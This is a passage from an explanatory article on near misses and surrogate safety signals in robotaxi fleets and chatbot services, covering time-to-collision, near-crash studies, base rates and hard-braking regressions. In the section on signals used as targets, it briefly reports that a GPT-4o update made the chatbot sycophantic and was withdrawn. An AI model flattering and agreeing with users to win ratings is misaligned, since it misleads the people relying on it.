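# Near misses and surrogate safety signals in driving fleets and chatbot deployments

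## What a surrogate safety signal is and how one is judged

A surrogate safety signal is an event or measurement that is more common than the harm of interest and that people use to estimate or warn of that harm. Traffic researchers have used such signals since at least the 1970s. They count near misses, which are events that could have ended in harm but did not, and measure quantities such as time-to-collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and path. Possible signals for companies that run chatbots include messages that an automated classifier marks as risky, thumbs-down ratings, sessions that users abandon, and answers that users cut short. Both industries use these signals because the harm itself is rare. So few trips end in a fatal crash, and so few conversations are followed by a death, that an operator who waits to count deaths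 will learn very little for a long time.

### How many miles a clean record needs

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. It is the denominator of any harm rate, and it limits how low a rate we can infer from a record with no harm. Suppose a fleet has driven N miles without a death, and let p be the true chance of a death per mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of N miles without a death is (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−pN) for small p. The highest death rate compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pN) = 0.05 gives pN = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, so p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this upper bound of about 3/N the rule of three.

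*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/N equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death before its operator could claim, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

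That figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the upper bound on the fatality rate from 3/N to about 4.7/N and increases the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the rate takes far more driving than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a human-level fatality rate to within 20%.

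The largest driverless fleet has only now reached distances of around 275 million miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) put its autonomous miles above 300 million by late October. This mileage alone doesn't show whether Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers, because the 275 million figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The mileage is ample for judging that combined category. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies that about 58 were expected and about three occurred. The 95% upper bound for three events in 271.3 million miles is roughly 0.03 per million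 miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21.

Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability specialist quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), said that this inference holds only if the system, its environment and its pattern of driving stay the same as the miles add up. But a robotaxi company revises its software and expands into new cities and onto new kinds of road. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, for example, and in November 2026 the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A company can have a good average over past miles and still have problems in a setting where it drove few of them.

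More common events reduce this difficulty because they give an answer before the system has changed much. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a crash-free fleet needs only 1.6 million miles to show that it does no worse than that. The hundred cars that needed 12.5 years to show this for deaths could show it for crashes in under four weeks. The rule of three also applies to chatbots. Suppose a service hosts a billion conversations a week, and its operator closely examines a million of them and finds no harm. The upper bound is then three harmful conversations per million, so there could still be as many as 3,000 a week.

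### The accident pyramid and its critics

Fast results are of little use unless the common event is related to the rare one. The traditional argument that the two are related is the accident pyramid, which Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed for factories in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none.

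Christer Hydén, a Swedish traffic researcher, later drew a pyramid for roads. *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) describes its broad base as undisturbed passages, in which road users do not affect each other. Above these are interactions, then potential collisions, in which two road users have come too close to continue safely, then near-crashes, with crashes at the tip. The levels are stages of one process. As the gap between two cars shrinks, a driver may notice the danger and brake or swerve. The event ends as a near-crash if the manoeuvre works, and as a crash if it fails or nobody attempts it.

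The pyramid contains two claims that are easily confused. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that minor events outnumber severe ones. The second is that minor and severe events have the same causes, so an organisation that removes the minor ones will also prevent the severe ones. Critics object to this second claim because crashes differ in kind as well as in severity. Rear-end collisions, drifts off the road and collisions at junctions each have their own typical times, places and causes, and the mix of kinds changes from one level of severity to the next. Similarly, a refinery can halve its injury count with better flooring and safer ladders without making the pressure valve that could destroy the plant any safer.

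Waymo's figures roughly show how much a pyramid's shape can vary between drivers. The rates below are crashes per million miles, with the human benchmark adjusted for where Waymo's cars drive.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

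Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each serious one, while Waymo's cars have about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes, but about three occurred. The Waymo ratio is very uncertain because it is based on so few serious crashes. The human benchmark also includes a correction for unreported injuries that the serious category lacks, although removing it would widen the gap. The mix of crash types is also consistent with a higher ratio for Waymo. Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those in the human benchmark, while crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. The human ratio overestimates serious crashes in this case, but it could underestimate them for another system, such as an automated driver that is gentle in ordinary traffic but fails to detect some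 unusual hazard.

A near-crash's value as a surrogate also depends on its severity. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* graded near-crashes by severity and found them informative specifically at the high and moderate levels. Less severe events look more like ordinary driving, so they are weaker evidence of danger.

### Three tests

The pyramid is therefore a hypothesis, and each proposed signal needs its own evidence. Three tests cover most of the ways a signal can fail. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) set out two of them in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, where they asked whether near-crashes could substitute for crashes in a study of instrumented cars.

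**Common cause.** The signal must have the same causes as the harm, or very similar ones. Guo and colleagues thought this very difficult, perhaps impossible, to establish from event counts, because crashes have many causes that combine in many ways. They checked indirectly by comparing how often factors such as drowsiness or an icy road appeared before each kind of event. This comparison can reveal a mismatch but can't prove that the causes are the same.

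The signal must track the harm, which means its frequency must rise and fall with the frequency of the harm across whatever units an analyst wants to compare, whether drivers, roads, software versions or groups of users. Guo and colleagues showed that the ideal is a constant ratio between the two. Suppose a million miles of dry driving produce 10 crashes and 100 near-crashes, and a million miles in rain produce 20 crashes and 200 near-crashes. Rain doubles the risk by either measure. If the wet miles had produced only 120 near-crashes, an analyst who relied on near-crashes would have wrongly concluded that rain raises the risk by only a fifth. The comparison has to use rates, because raw counts of almost any two road events rise together as the miles driven increase.

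**Response to change.** When someone alters the system, the signal must move in the same direction as the harm. This goes beyond tracking, which concerns existing differences between unaltered units. A signal can pass the common cause and tracking tests and still fail this one, and the standard example comes from medicine.

Doctors in the 1980s knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produced frequent extra beats. The link was strong and had a plausible mechanism, since disordered rhythms cause many sudden deaths. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, believing the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief by randomly assigning patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug to either stay on treatment or receive a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and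 flecainide, than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early. These drugs suppressed the extra beats, which doctors had treated as a signal of risk, but harmed patients because they could also provoke lethal rhythms.

The irregular beats remained a useful marker of which patients were in danger, even though they were a bad target for treatment. Any signal that engineers use to steer a product can likewise be useful for spotting danger but bad as a target. An operator could retune its cars' software to brake more softly and record fewer hard stops while the cars hit more things. Ratings have already caused this kind of problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the chatbot sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree with its users.

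Whether a signal is valid depends on what it is used for. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking, describes a long-running debate among traffic researchers in which a surrogate is valid if it leads to the same conclusion as crash data for the purpose at hand. A signal used to rank roads by danger has to track crash risk from one road to another. Deciding whether a software change made a fleet safer requires a signal that responds when the fleet's crash risk changes, and evidence that a signal ranks roads correctly doesn't show that it will.

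### False alarms, misses and base rates

A signal can pass all three tests and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. This happens when the base rate, the share of all cases in which harm follows, is low. In an invented example, 10 of one million chatbot conversations precede serious harm. A classifier correctly flags 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Precede harm | Do not | Total |
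|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 1,000 | about 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,990 | about 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in a hundred of this classifier's flags are true, even though it is excellent by most standards, missing one harmful case in ten and falsely flagging one harmless case in a thousand. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 900 (0.9 divided by 0.001), but the odds started at about one in 100,000, so they stay below one in 100. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would still leave about 100 false flags and 9 true ones in every million cases.

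The classifier is very useful for sorting conversations for human review, because a team can find nine of the ten dangerous ones by reading 1,009 conversations instead of a million. But if each flag automatically triggered a drastic response, such as calling the police, that response would be wrong about 99% of the time.

The raw number of flags is close to useless as a measure of how much harm is occurring. Suppose the dangerous conversations double from 10 to 20. True flags rise from 9 to 18, and the total goes from about 1,009 to 1,018, a change of less than 1%. Now suppose that harm stays level but a new slang phrase or a news story pushes the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.11%. The total rises by about 100, eleven times as much as when harm doubled. To find the real trend, an operator would have to review the flagged conversations, or a random sample of them, and count the ones that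 were truly dangerous.

### What operators can observe

Fleet operators hold unusually good records for this work. Even the instrumented cars in the study that Guo and colleagues analysed logged acceleration, speed and position ten times a second and continuously filmed what the driver was doing. An automated car also tracks the road users around it, so its operator can reconstruct an encounter from both sides. Waymo uses such measurements to estimate how much a collision changed the vehicles' speed. It estimates that the change was less than one mile per hour in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A car's sensors record both the crash and the seconds before it, so the harm and the signal are usually in the same log. Records for human drivers are weaker. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator,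 estimates that about 32% of injury crashes never appear in a police report.

A chatbot operator can log the text and time of every message in a conversation and run classifiers over the text to produce risk scores. It can collect explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and infer implicit feedback from behaviour, as when a user rephrases a request, stops an answer halfway or closes the window. It generally cannot log outcomes. If a user acts on dangerous medical advice or comes to harm after a conversation about suicide, this happens outside the chat, perhaps weeks later, and the operator may learn of it from a lawsuit or a newspaper, or never. A user who stops writing may have died, recovered or switched to a competitor's product. Running the tracking test on a chatbot signal therefore requires finding the harms in outside records, such as court filings, hospital data or follow-up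 surveys, and then matching them to conversations.

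## Time-to-collision and near-crashes in driving studies

Traffic researchers first counted near misses by eye. In the late 1960s, Perkins and Harris of General Motors developed the traffic conflict technique, in which observers stand beside a road and count how often one road user makes another brake or swerve to avoid a collision. Guo and colleagues point out that this relies on the observers' judgement, so differences between observers can distort the result. Observers also tend to watch a site for only a few days, which is too short to record many crashes to compare with the near misses.

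In 1972 John Hayward proposed time-to-collision (TTC) as a number that could replace that judgement. TTC is the time left before two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and path. Hayward used it to measure the danger in a near miss, which he loosely defined as an event with "more than an ordinary amount of danger" for the people involved (quoted in Antonsson, 2024, *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*).

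TTC was hard to obtain on real roads until cars carried sensors. Between 2010 and 2013, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), an American study of everyday driving, equipped more than 3,300 volunteers' cars with cameras and forward radar. Automated cars record more, including the paths of nearby road users. Jiao and colleagues used paths that one automated fleet recorded at urban junctions in 2019. Some of these paths came from encounters between human road users that did not involve the automated car.

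### Three measures of a close call

For one car following another, TTC = g/Δv, where g is the gap between them and Δv is the closing speed (the follower's speed minus the leader's).

The required deceleration is the constant deceleration that would bring the closing speed Δv to zero just as the gap g runs out. A driver who brakes at a rate a removes the closing speed in Δv/a seconds. The average closing speed over that time is Δv/2, so the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a). Setting this equal to g gives a = Δv²/(2g).

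The two measures can give very different results for the same pair of encounters. In the invented cases below, both following vehicles are 1.5 seconds from a collision.

| | Car park | Main road |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3 m | 30 m |
| Closing speed | 2 m/s | 20 m/s |
| TTC | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Braking needed, starting now | 0.67 m/s² | 6.7 m/s² |
| Braking needed, starting in one second | 2 m/s² | 20 m/s² |
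| Closing speed at impact if nobody brakes | 7 km/h | 72 km/h |

In *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data*, Lu, He and colleagues (2021) assumed that a car can brake at no more than 6.8 m/s² and that a driver takes one second to react. On those figures, the driver in the car park has time to react and still stop fairly gently. The driver on the main road can avoid the crash only by braking almost as hard as possible at once, and after a one-second delay braking can no longer prevent it. The two cases differ because the required deceleration equals Δv/(2 × TTC), so at any fixed TTC it grows in proportion to the closing speed.

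Researchers noticed this weakness in time-to-collision (TTC) long ago. Antonsson, whose company promotes a rival measure, quotes van der Horst's finding that severe conflicts have a low TTC but not every low-TTC conflict is severe. Antonsson also quotes Brown's observation that once two cars touch, the minimum TTC is zero whether one nudged the other or hit it at 70 miles per hour.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the patch of road where the paths cross and the other arriving there. If a car clears that patch 0.8 seconds before a cyclist reaches it, the PET is 0.8 seconds. Analysts measure PET from what happened, without forecasting speed or path. However, an evasive manoeuvre can hide the danger. If a cyclist brakes to a halt just short of a turning lorry, then waits five seconds before riding on, the PET is long even though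 the lorry nearly hit the cyclist.

Researchers also disagree about how low a TTC must be to count as a conflict. *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* (2025), an American research report, gives 1.5 seconds as the usual threshold for both automated and human-driven cars. The researchers found that automated cars took an average of 0.95 seconds to react on freeways and 1.05 seconds on other main roads. When they used those times as thresholds, they found no conflicts in their data. Faster reactions are a fair reason to accept a shorter TTC, but the absence of conflicts is weak evidence of safety. Lowering a threshold can only reduce the count, and a car that reacts quickly still needs grip and distance to stop.

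How a study defines a near miss can greatly change how many it counts. Guo and colleagues cite simulation studies with about 20,000 conflicts for every real crash, whereas the instrumented cars in their own data had about 11 near-crashes per crash. A fleet's near-miss rate therefore means little without the definition used to calculate it.

### When speed and path change

When the following car is no faster than the car ahead, the two would never collide at their current speeds, so analysts set time-to-collision (TTC) to infinity and treat the moment as safe. That judgment can be badly wrong in dense, fast traffic.

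Suppose one car is following another 5 m behind, both at 30 m/s (108 km/h). TTC is infinite because their speeds are equal. The leader then brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower takes one second to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 2 m, the closing speed is 6 m/s and TTC has dropped to a third of a second. If the leader keeps braking, the follower would have to brake at 15 m/s² to avoid a collision, more than twice what Lu and colleagues thought was possible for a car.

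Some measures include the leader's braking in the calculation. One is the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD), the distance that would separate the cars if both braked to a stop and the follower started late. With equal braking and a one-second delay, the PICUD for these two cars is −25 m, which means they would crash. This version of PICUD also produces many warnings about ordinary driving, because when both cars are travelling at the same speed, it flags every driver who follows less than one second behind, and most of those drivers arrive safely.

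Assuming a constant path causes other errors. A driver who comes up behind a slow lorry and is about to overtake may briefly have a short TTC without being in any danger. Yan, Feng and colleagues found the opposite error, a crash with no warning, in the simulations they used to compare measures in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*. To judge each warning, they replayed what the other car went on to do from every moment of a simulated trip and calculated whether the subject car could still avoid a crash. A useful warning has to come while the car can still do so.

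In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a car cut in from the next lane and caused a crash. Time-to-collision (TTC) gave no warning because the calculation considered only vehicles already in the subject car's lane. In another, two cars moved into the same lane from different sides and collided, and TTC gave no warning because the car in front was faster. They also tested a measure that assumes the other driver will do the worst thing possible. It gave a timely warning of the cut-in but also raised a false alarm during a normal overtaking manoeuvre. These results come from three simulated encounters, so they don't show how often the measures would fail on real roads.

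### How researchers find near-crashes in telemetry

Because each formula fails in some cases, the large driving studies used measurements only to find candidate events and had people judge them. *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* (McClafferty and Walker, 2024) describes the procedure at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. Software scans the telemetry for suspicious moments, then trained reviewers watch the video to see whether anything dangerous happened and label the confirmed events.

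The institute worked out much of this in an earlier project, reported in *The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006). The researchers fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with sensors and five video channels, and recorded 241 drivers over about two million miles. The drivers had no special instructions and no experimenter in the car.

The software flagged any braking or acceleration of at least 0.6 g (about 5.9 m/s²) and any sideways acceleration of at least 0.7 g. It also flagged braking of at least 0.5 g if the forward TTC was four seconds or less, and braking between 0.4 g and 0.5 g if the car ahead was also within 100 feet. Other triggers detected sudden swerves and vehicles closing fast from behind. Drivers could also flag an event by pressing a button near the mirror.

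Each trigger saved 90 seconds of video, 60 before it and 30 after. The researchers set loose thresholds so that they would miss few real events, which left them with more video to review. Reviewers went through more than 110,000 triggers, or about 2,700 hours of video if they watched every clip in full, and confirmed 10,548 events, fewer than one for every ten triggers.

McClafferty and Walker list four conditions for a near-crash: nothing was hit, the manoeuvre that caused the conflict was not planned, someone had to take evasive action, and that action had to be rapid. As a guide, the person reacting often has two seconds or less before the potential impact. Telemetry can measure that time, but a reviewer usually has to look at the event to tell whether a driver swerved out of necessity or impatience.

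Reviewers can grade a crash's severity by its injuries, damage and impact forces. A near-crash has none of these, and the force of the evasive manoeuvre is a poor substitute because drivers often brake harder than they need to. McClafferty and Walker therefore defined four severity levels using relative speed, time-to-collision and the type of conflict. Reviewers can raise the level if the other party is especially vulnerable, and they can use some judgement. Reference materials and training made the reviewers agree more often.

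*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* applied severity ratings on a larger scale, to 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP 2, but it left the most extreme crashes, which an operator most wants to predict, for future research.

The 100-Car procedure produced this database:

| Event | Number |
|---|---|
| Crashes with complete data | 69 |
| Near-crashes | 761 |
| Incidents (less urgent conflicts) | 8,295 |

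Another 13 crashes lacked complete data. The researchers counted any measurable contact with an object as a crash. Of the 69 crashes, 36 were low-force contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police, and only five involved an injury or an airbag. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how near-crashes relate to minor collisions, but very little about how they relate to deaths.

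### Can a formula replace the reviewers?

An operator with millions of miles of telemetry would like to identify near-crashes without reviewing video. Dingus and colleagues concluded in 2006 that this wasn't feasible, because the speeds, distances and braking in near-crashes were virtually identical to those in common, harmless driving situations. Sensors and methods have improved since then, and Jiao and colleagues provide a much larger test.

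The study reconstructed the paths of cars and nearby road users from SHRP 2 records and compared five measures on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes. It also used 3,777 stretches of safe driving from the same recordings to count false alarms. The version of time-to-collision (TTC) it tested covers sideways as well as forward movement. The study's own measure, the generalised surrogate safety measure (GSSM), is a neural network trained only on ordinary driving. It learns how much space road users normally keep in given circumstances and scores an encounter by how unusually small the gap is.

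The table shows each measure's precision (the share of its alerts that were correct) at two levels of recall (the share of dangerous events that it caught). The last column gives the median warning time with each measure set for its best overall accuracy.

| Measure | Precision at 80% recall | Precision at 90% recall | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 89% | 81% | 2.6 s |
| Anticipated collision time (distance over closing rate) | 85% | 80% | 2.8 s |
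| TTC in two dimensions | 87% | 67% | 2.8 s |
| Time advantage (a predicted PET) | 74% | 64% | 1.7 s |
| Emergency index (evasive effort needed) | 71% | 54% | 2.3 s |

At 80% recall, time-to-collision (TTC) nearly matches the neural network and warns slightly earlier. But catching enough of the hardest cases to reach 90% recall requires a threshold so loose that roughly 30% of the safe stretches trigger an alert.

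About two in five cases in this test were dangerous. The share is far smaller on a real road, so most alerts at that setting would be false.

The test was also easier for the measures than real use would be. SHRP 2 did not record which nearby road user the car had almost hit, so Jiao and colleagues identified it by a vote among the competing measures and dropped events where the vote was unclear. This removed many of the confusing cases. They also excluded events with missing or unusable sensor data, and only 110 of the 1,942 crashes in the original records reached the final comparison. The scores therefore mostly measure how well a formula recognises near-crashes that human reviewers had already found.

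Telling severe near-crashes from mild ones is harder still. Lu and colleagues took 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car data, all but one of them near-crashes, and used the drivers' braking to sort them into 28 high-risk events and 57 milder ones. They then tuned six measures, including TTC and required deceleration, so that each caught all 28 high-risk events. Precision was only about 35%, compared with 33% for simply flagging all 85 events.

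One event accounted for much of the poor performance of time-to-collision (TTC). Two cars were travelling fast at nearly the same speed, so TTC stayed high, and Lu and colleagues had to raise its threshold to 4.5 seconds to catch the event. No measure was best on every criterion. TTC was the quickest to compute, but it gave relatively late warnings and was sensitive to errors in the measured closing speed.

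### Near-crashes as substitutes for crashes

Guo and colleagues used the 100-Car events to test whether near-crashes can substitute for crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 contributing factors, such as drowsiness or a wet road, and near-crashes had 2.14. No factor appeared only in crashes. Guo and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that crashes and near-crashes have different causes.

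Two details in the same data make that conclusion less certain. Dingus and colleagues found that all 14 crashes into a vehicle ahead happened when that vehicle had stopped, while the milder conflicts mostly involved one that was still moving. Only 5 of the 14 drivers who crashed had tried to avoid the vehicle ahead, compared with all 377 drivers in the matching near-crashes.

Some of that difference follows from the definition, since a near-crash requires somebody to react in time. Sleepiness and distraction are dangerous largely because they stop people from reacting, so a sample of near-crashes will tend to contain too few drivers who failed to react for those reasons. Guo and colleagues argued that the difference does no harm, because a driver's reaction decides the outcome and is not itself a risk factor, but this doesn't account for risk factors that work by preventing the reaction.

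Drivers who had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes, with each additional near-crash associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. Guo and colleagues also found an almost perfect linear relationship (R² = 0.99) between crash and near-crash counts across types of weather. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because people do most of their driving in clear weather and so have most of their crashes and near-crashes in it.

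The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varied with the road surface. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers on dry roads had 334 near-crashes and 8 crashes, or about 42 to one. On wet, icy or otherwise poor surfaces, they had 46 near-crashes and 7 crashes, or less than seven to one. Guo and colleagues suggest that bad conditions leave less room for mistakes, so an error that a driver could have corrected on a dry road ends in a crash.

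A changing ratio biases any estimate of risk that relies on near-crashes. Guo and colleagues measured the bias with odds ratios, which compare how common a factor is before an event with how common it is in ordinary driving. Drivers were drowsy in 14 of the 69 crashes and in 599 of 17,344 randomly chosen moments, so the odds ratio is (14/55) ÷ (599/16,745), or about 7.1. Adding the near-crashes lowered it to 4.3 and also lowered the odds ratio for every other factor they tried. The brackets below give 95% confidence intervals.

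| Factor | Crashes only | Crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 (3.94–12.87) | 4.32 (3.48–5.36) |
| Complex distracting task | 5.58 (2.23–13.98) | 4.29 (3.11–5.91) |
| Poor road surface | 3.11 (1.81–5.33) | 1.56 (1.28–1.90) |
| Bad weather | 1.79 (0.89–3.63) | 1.12 (0.87–1.44) |
| Dusk, dawn or darkness | 1.40 (0.86–2.28) | 1.21 (1.04–1.40) |

Adding near-crashes to the crash data made every estimate more precise but also lower. Guo and colleagues call the result conservative, since a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous in crashes. This is a good argument for using near-crashes to search for risk factors, but the same bias makes them unreliable for showing that a risk is low. An operator who used near-crashes to check how its cars cope with slippery roads could get a narrow confidence interval around a figure that is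 much too low. The bias ran in the same direction for all five factors, but this was one small study and the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

### The scenario-mix error

The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies even more between types of conflict than between road surfaces. Drivers in the 100-Car study had about 25 near-crashes for every crash with a vehicle ahead, but only two for every crash that involved no other road user. With objects in the road, they had six near-crashes and nine crashes. A total count of near-crashes gives most weight to the type of conflict that produces the most near-crashes, which may not be the type that injures the most people.

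Bärgman, Zhao and Flannagan (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment*, showed how near-crash counts can mislead anyone who assesses an automated driving system. In SHRP 2, they found about 115 near-crashes for each severe rear-end crash, but only about 16 for each severe crash in which a car turned across another's path. A near-crash of the turning type therefore corresponds to about seven times as many severe crashes as a rear-end near-crash.

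Their remedy is to give each scenario a multiplier, the number of near-crashes that corresponds to one severe crash. An analyst divides each scenario's near-crashes by its multiplier before adding up the results. In the invented example below, a fleet receives a software update that makes it much better at following other cars but worse at crossing junctions. The multipliers are 1,000 for rear-end conflicts (0.1% severe) and 25 for crossing conflicts (4% severe).

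| | Near-crashes before | Near-crashes after | Expected severe crashes before | Expected severe crashes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 1,000 | 200 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Crossing | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 1,050 | 300 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Near-crashes fall by 71%, but expected severe crashes rise by 40%. A manager who saw only the near-crash total would approve an update that made the fleet more dangerous.

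Whether the update does net harm depends heavily on the multipliers. It removes 800 rear-end near-crashes and adds 50 crossing ones, so it does net harm only if a crossing near-crash represents more than 16 times as much severe harm as a rear-end one. In the invented fleet the ratio is 40, so the update does net harm. With the SHRP 2 multipliers of 115 and 16, the ratio is about seven, and the same update would cut expected severe crashes by about a third. Even then, the 71% fall in the simple total would overstate the improvement by more than a factor of two.

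Multipliers are hard to estimate accurately because they require data on severe crashes, and the rarity of severe crashes is the reason for using near-crashes. Suppose the 4% figure for crossings came from four severe crashes and 100 near-crashes. Chance alone would leave a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 10%. The update would reduce expected severe crashes by about 16% at the bottom of that range and increase them by about 70% at the top.

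Multipliers from human drivers may also be wrong for an automated system. The calculation assumes that, within each scenario, the system reduces severe crashes and near-crashes by the same percentage. Bärgman and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unjustified, and that one can rise while the other falls. If an automated car drove gently but sometimes failed to detect crossing vehicles, it could have fewer near-crashes with them but more severe crashes. A multiplier based on human driving would then wrongly predict fewer severe crashes because near-crashes had fallen.

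## Hard braking as a sign of crash risk: Google's study of two states

A hard-braking event is any deceleration beyond a set threshold. It is easier to detect than a short time-to-collision because it requires only a record of the car's own speed, so researchers can use ordinary cars to count hard-braking events across a whole road network. Drivers often brake hard to avoid a crash, but they also do it when a light changes or they nearly miss a turning.

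In *From Lagging to Leading* (January 2026), Yechen Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested hard braking as a surrogate for crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. Roads with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, though the link was far stronger in Virginia than in California. Google has a commercial interest in this result because it is preparing to offer its braking data to transport agencies through Google Maps Platform (Arora and Li, 2026, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*).

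### How cars and phones detect a hard stop

The braking data came from Android Auto, Google's system for showing a phone's apps on a car's screen. While the driver is navigating, the car sends its wheel speed to the system, and Google's software records an event when the car slows at more than 3 m/s². A car that drops from 15 m/s to 12 m/s in one second is at the threshold. The threshold is about half the deceleration that triggered a video review in the 100-Car study, so the count includes many firm but ordinary stops.

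Far more drivers navigate with a phone that isn't connected to the car, but braking is hard to detect with such a phone because it may be lying at any angle, and dropping it produces a larger jolt than most braking does. In *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services*, Liu, Racz and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish hard braking from other jolts. They used data from phones that were connected to cars, where the wheel speed showed which jolts were hard braking, defined here as a deceleration of at least 5 m/s².

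Liu and colleagues scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The network scored 0.83, a rule based on the phone's GPS speed scored 0.22, and a rule based on the raw accelerometer scored 0.005. The GPS rule scored 0.97 on a different measure that ignores base rates, but it did badly in practice because real hard braking is so rare among the jolts a phone records. They also compared the phone data with crash records from five American regions. In most regions, the correlation rose as they required more certainty that a jolt was braking.

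The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of sensor. *Connected Vehicle Trajectory Data to Screen Network for Hard-Braking and Hard-Acceleration Events* (Sakhare, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.6 million decelerations of at least 0.2 g, 160,000 of at least 0.3 g, 19,000 of at least 0.4 g and 2,800 above 0.5 g during three months of driving near interstate exits. Raising the threshold from roughly 0.3 g, which Google used in 2026, to roughly 0.5 g, which it used in 2022, would have removed 98% of the events of at least 0.3 g.

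A company that buys braking data may not know that the threshold has changed. For a month in 2022, a supplier to the Indiana researchers lowered its threshold from 3.13 to 2.67 m/s². If the pattern near the exits held generally, that change would have roughly tripled the count. So Sakhare and colleagues calculated decelerations themselves from the raw speed records.

### How the regression works

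Li and colleagues divided each state's roads into short segments. They matched each segment with its police-reported crashes over ten years (about 1.7 million in all), its estimated traffic, and its rate of hard braking in September 2025. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did. The 18-fold difference seems to come from comparing one month of braking with one month of crashes, because the segments in the analysis averaged about ten crashes each over the decade. Even so, this wider coverage is a large advantage for an agency that wants current information about a road.

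For each segment, let V be the yearly traffic, L the length, m the number of years of crash data and h the number of hard-braking events per mile driven. The model for the number of crashes, Y, is

Google's study models crash counts, Y, with a negative binomial regression: Y ~ NB(V × L × m × λ, κ), where ln λ = β₀ + β₁ log h + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ. The expected number of crashes is the exposure, V × L × m, multiplied by the crash rate, λ. The log of the crash rate is a linear function of the log of the hard-braking rate, h, and the other variables, x₂ to xₚ. The parameter κ describes how widely crash counts vary around the expected number.

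The product V × L × m is the exposure in vehicle miles, and λ is the crash rate per unit of exposure. The x terms control for road type, number of lanes, changes in the number of lanes, road curvature, and whether the segment has a ramp. Since the effects add on a log scale, each one multiplies the crash rate. If the coefficient for a ramp is β, having a ramp multiplies the rate by e^β. The paper's abstract also lists slope and speed profile as controls, but its regression results contain no coefficient for either.

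NB stands for negative binomial. A simpler model, the Poisson, assumes that the variance of a crash count equals its mean, μ. Real counts vary more than that, because two segments with the same lanes and traffic can differ in drainage or sight lines. In the usual form of the negative binomial, the variance is μ + κμ². If κ were 0.5, a segment with ten expected crashes would have a variance of 60, compared with 10 under the Poisson. An analyst who ignored this extra variation would be too confident in every coefficient.

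### How strong the link is

The percentages below follow from the published coefficients if the logarithm is natural. The paper doesn't state the base.

| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
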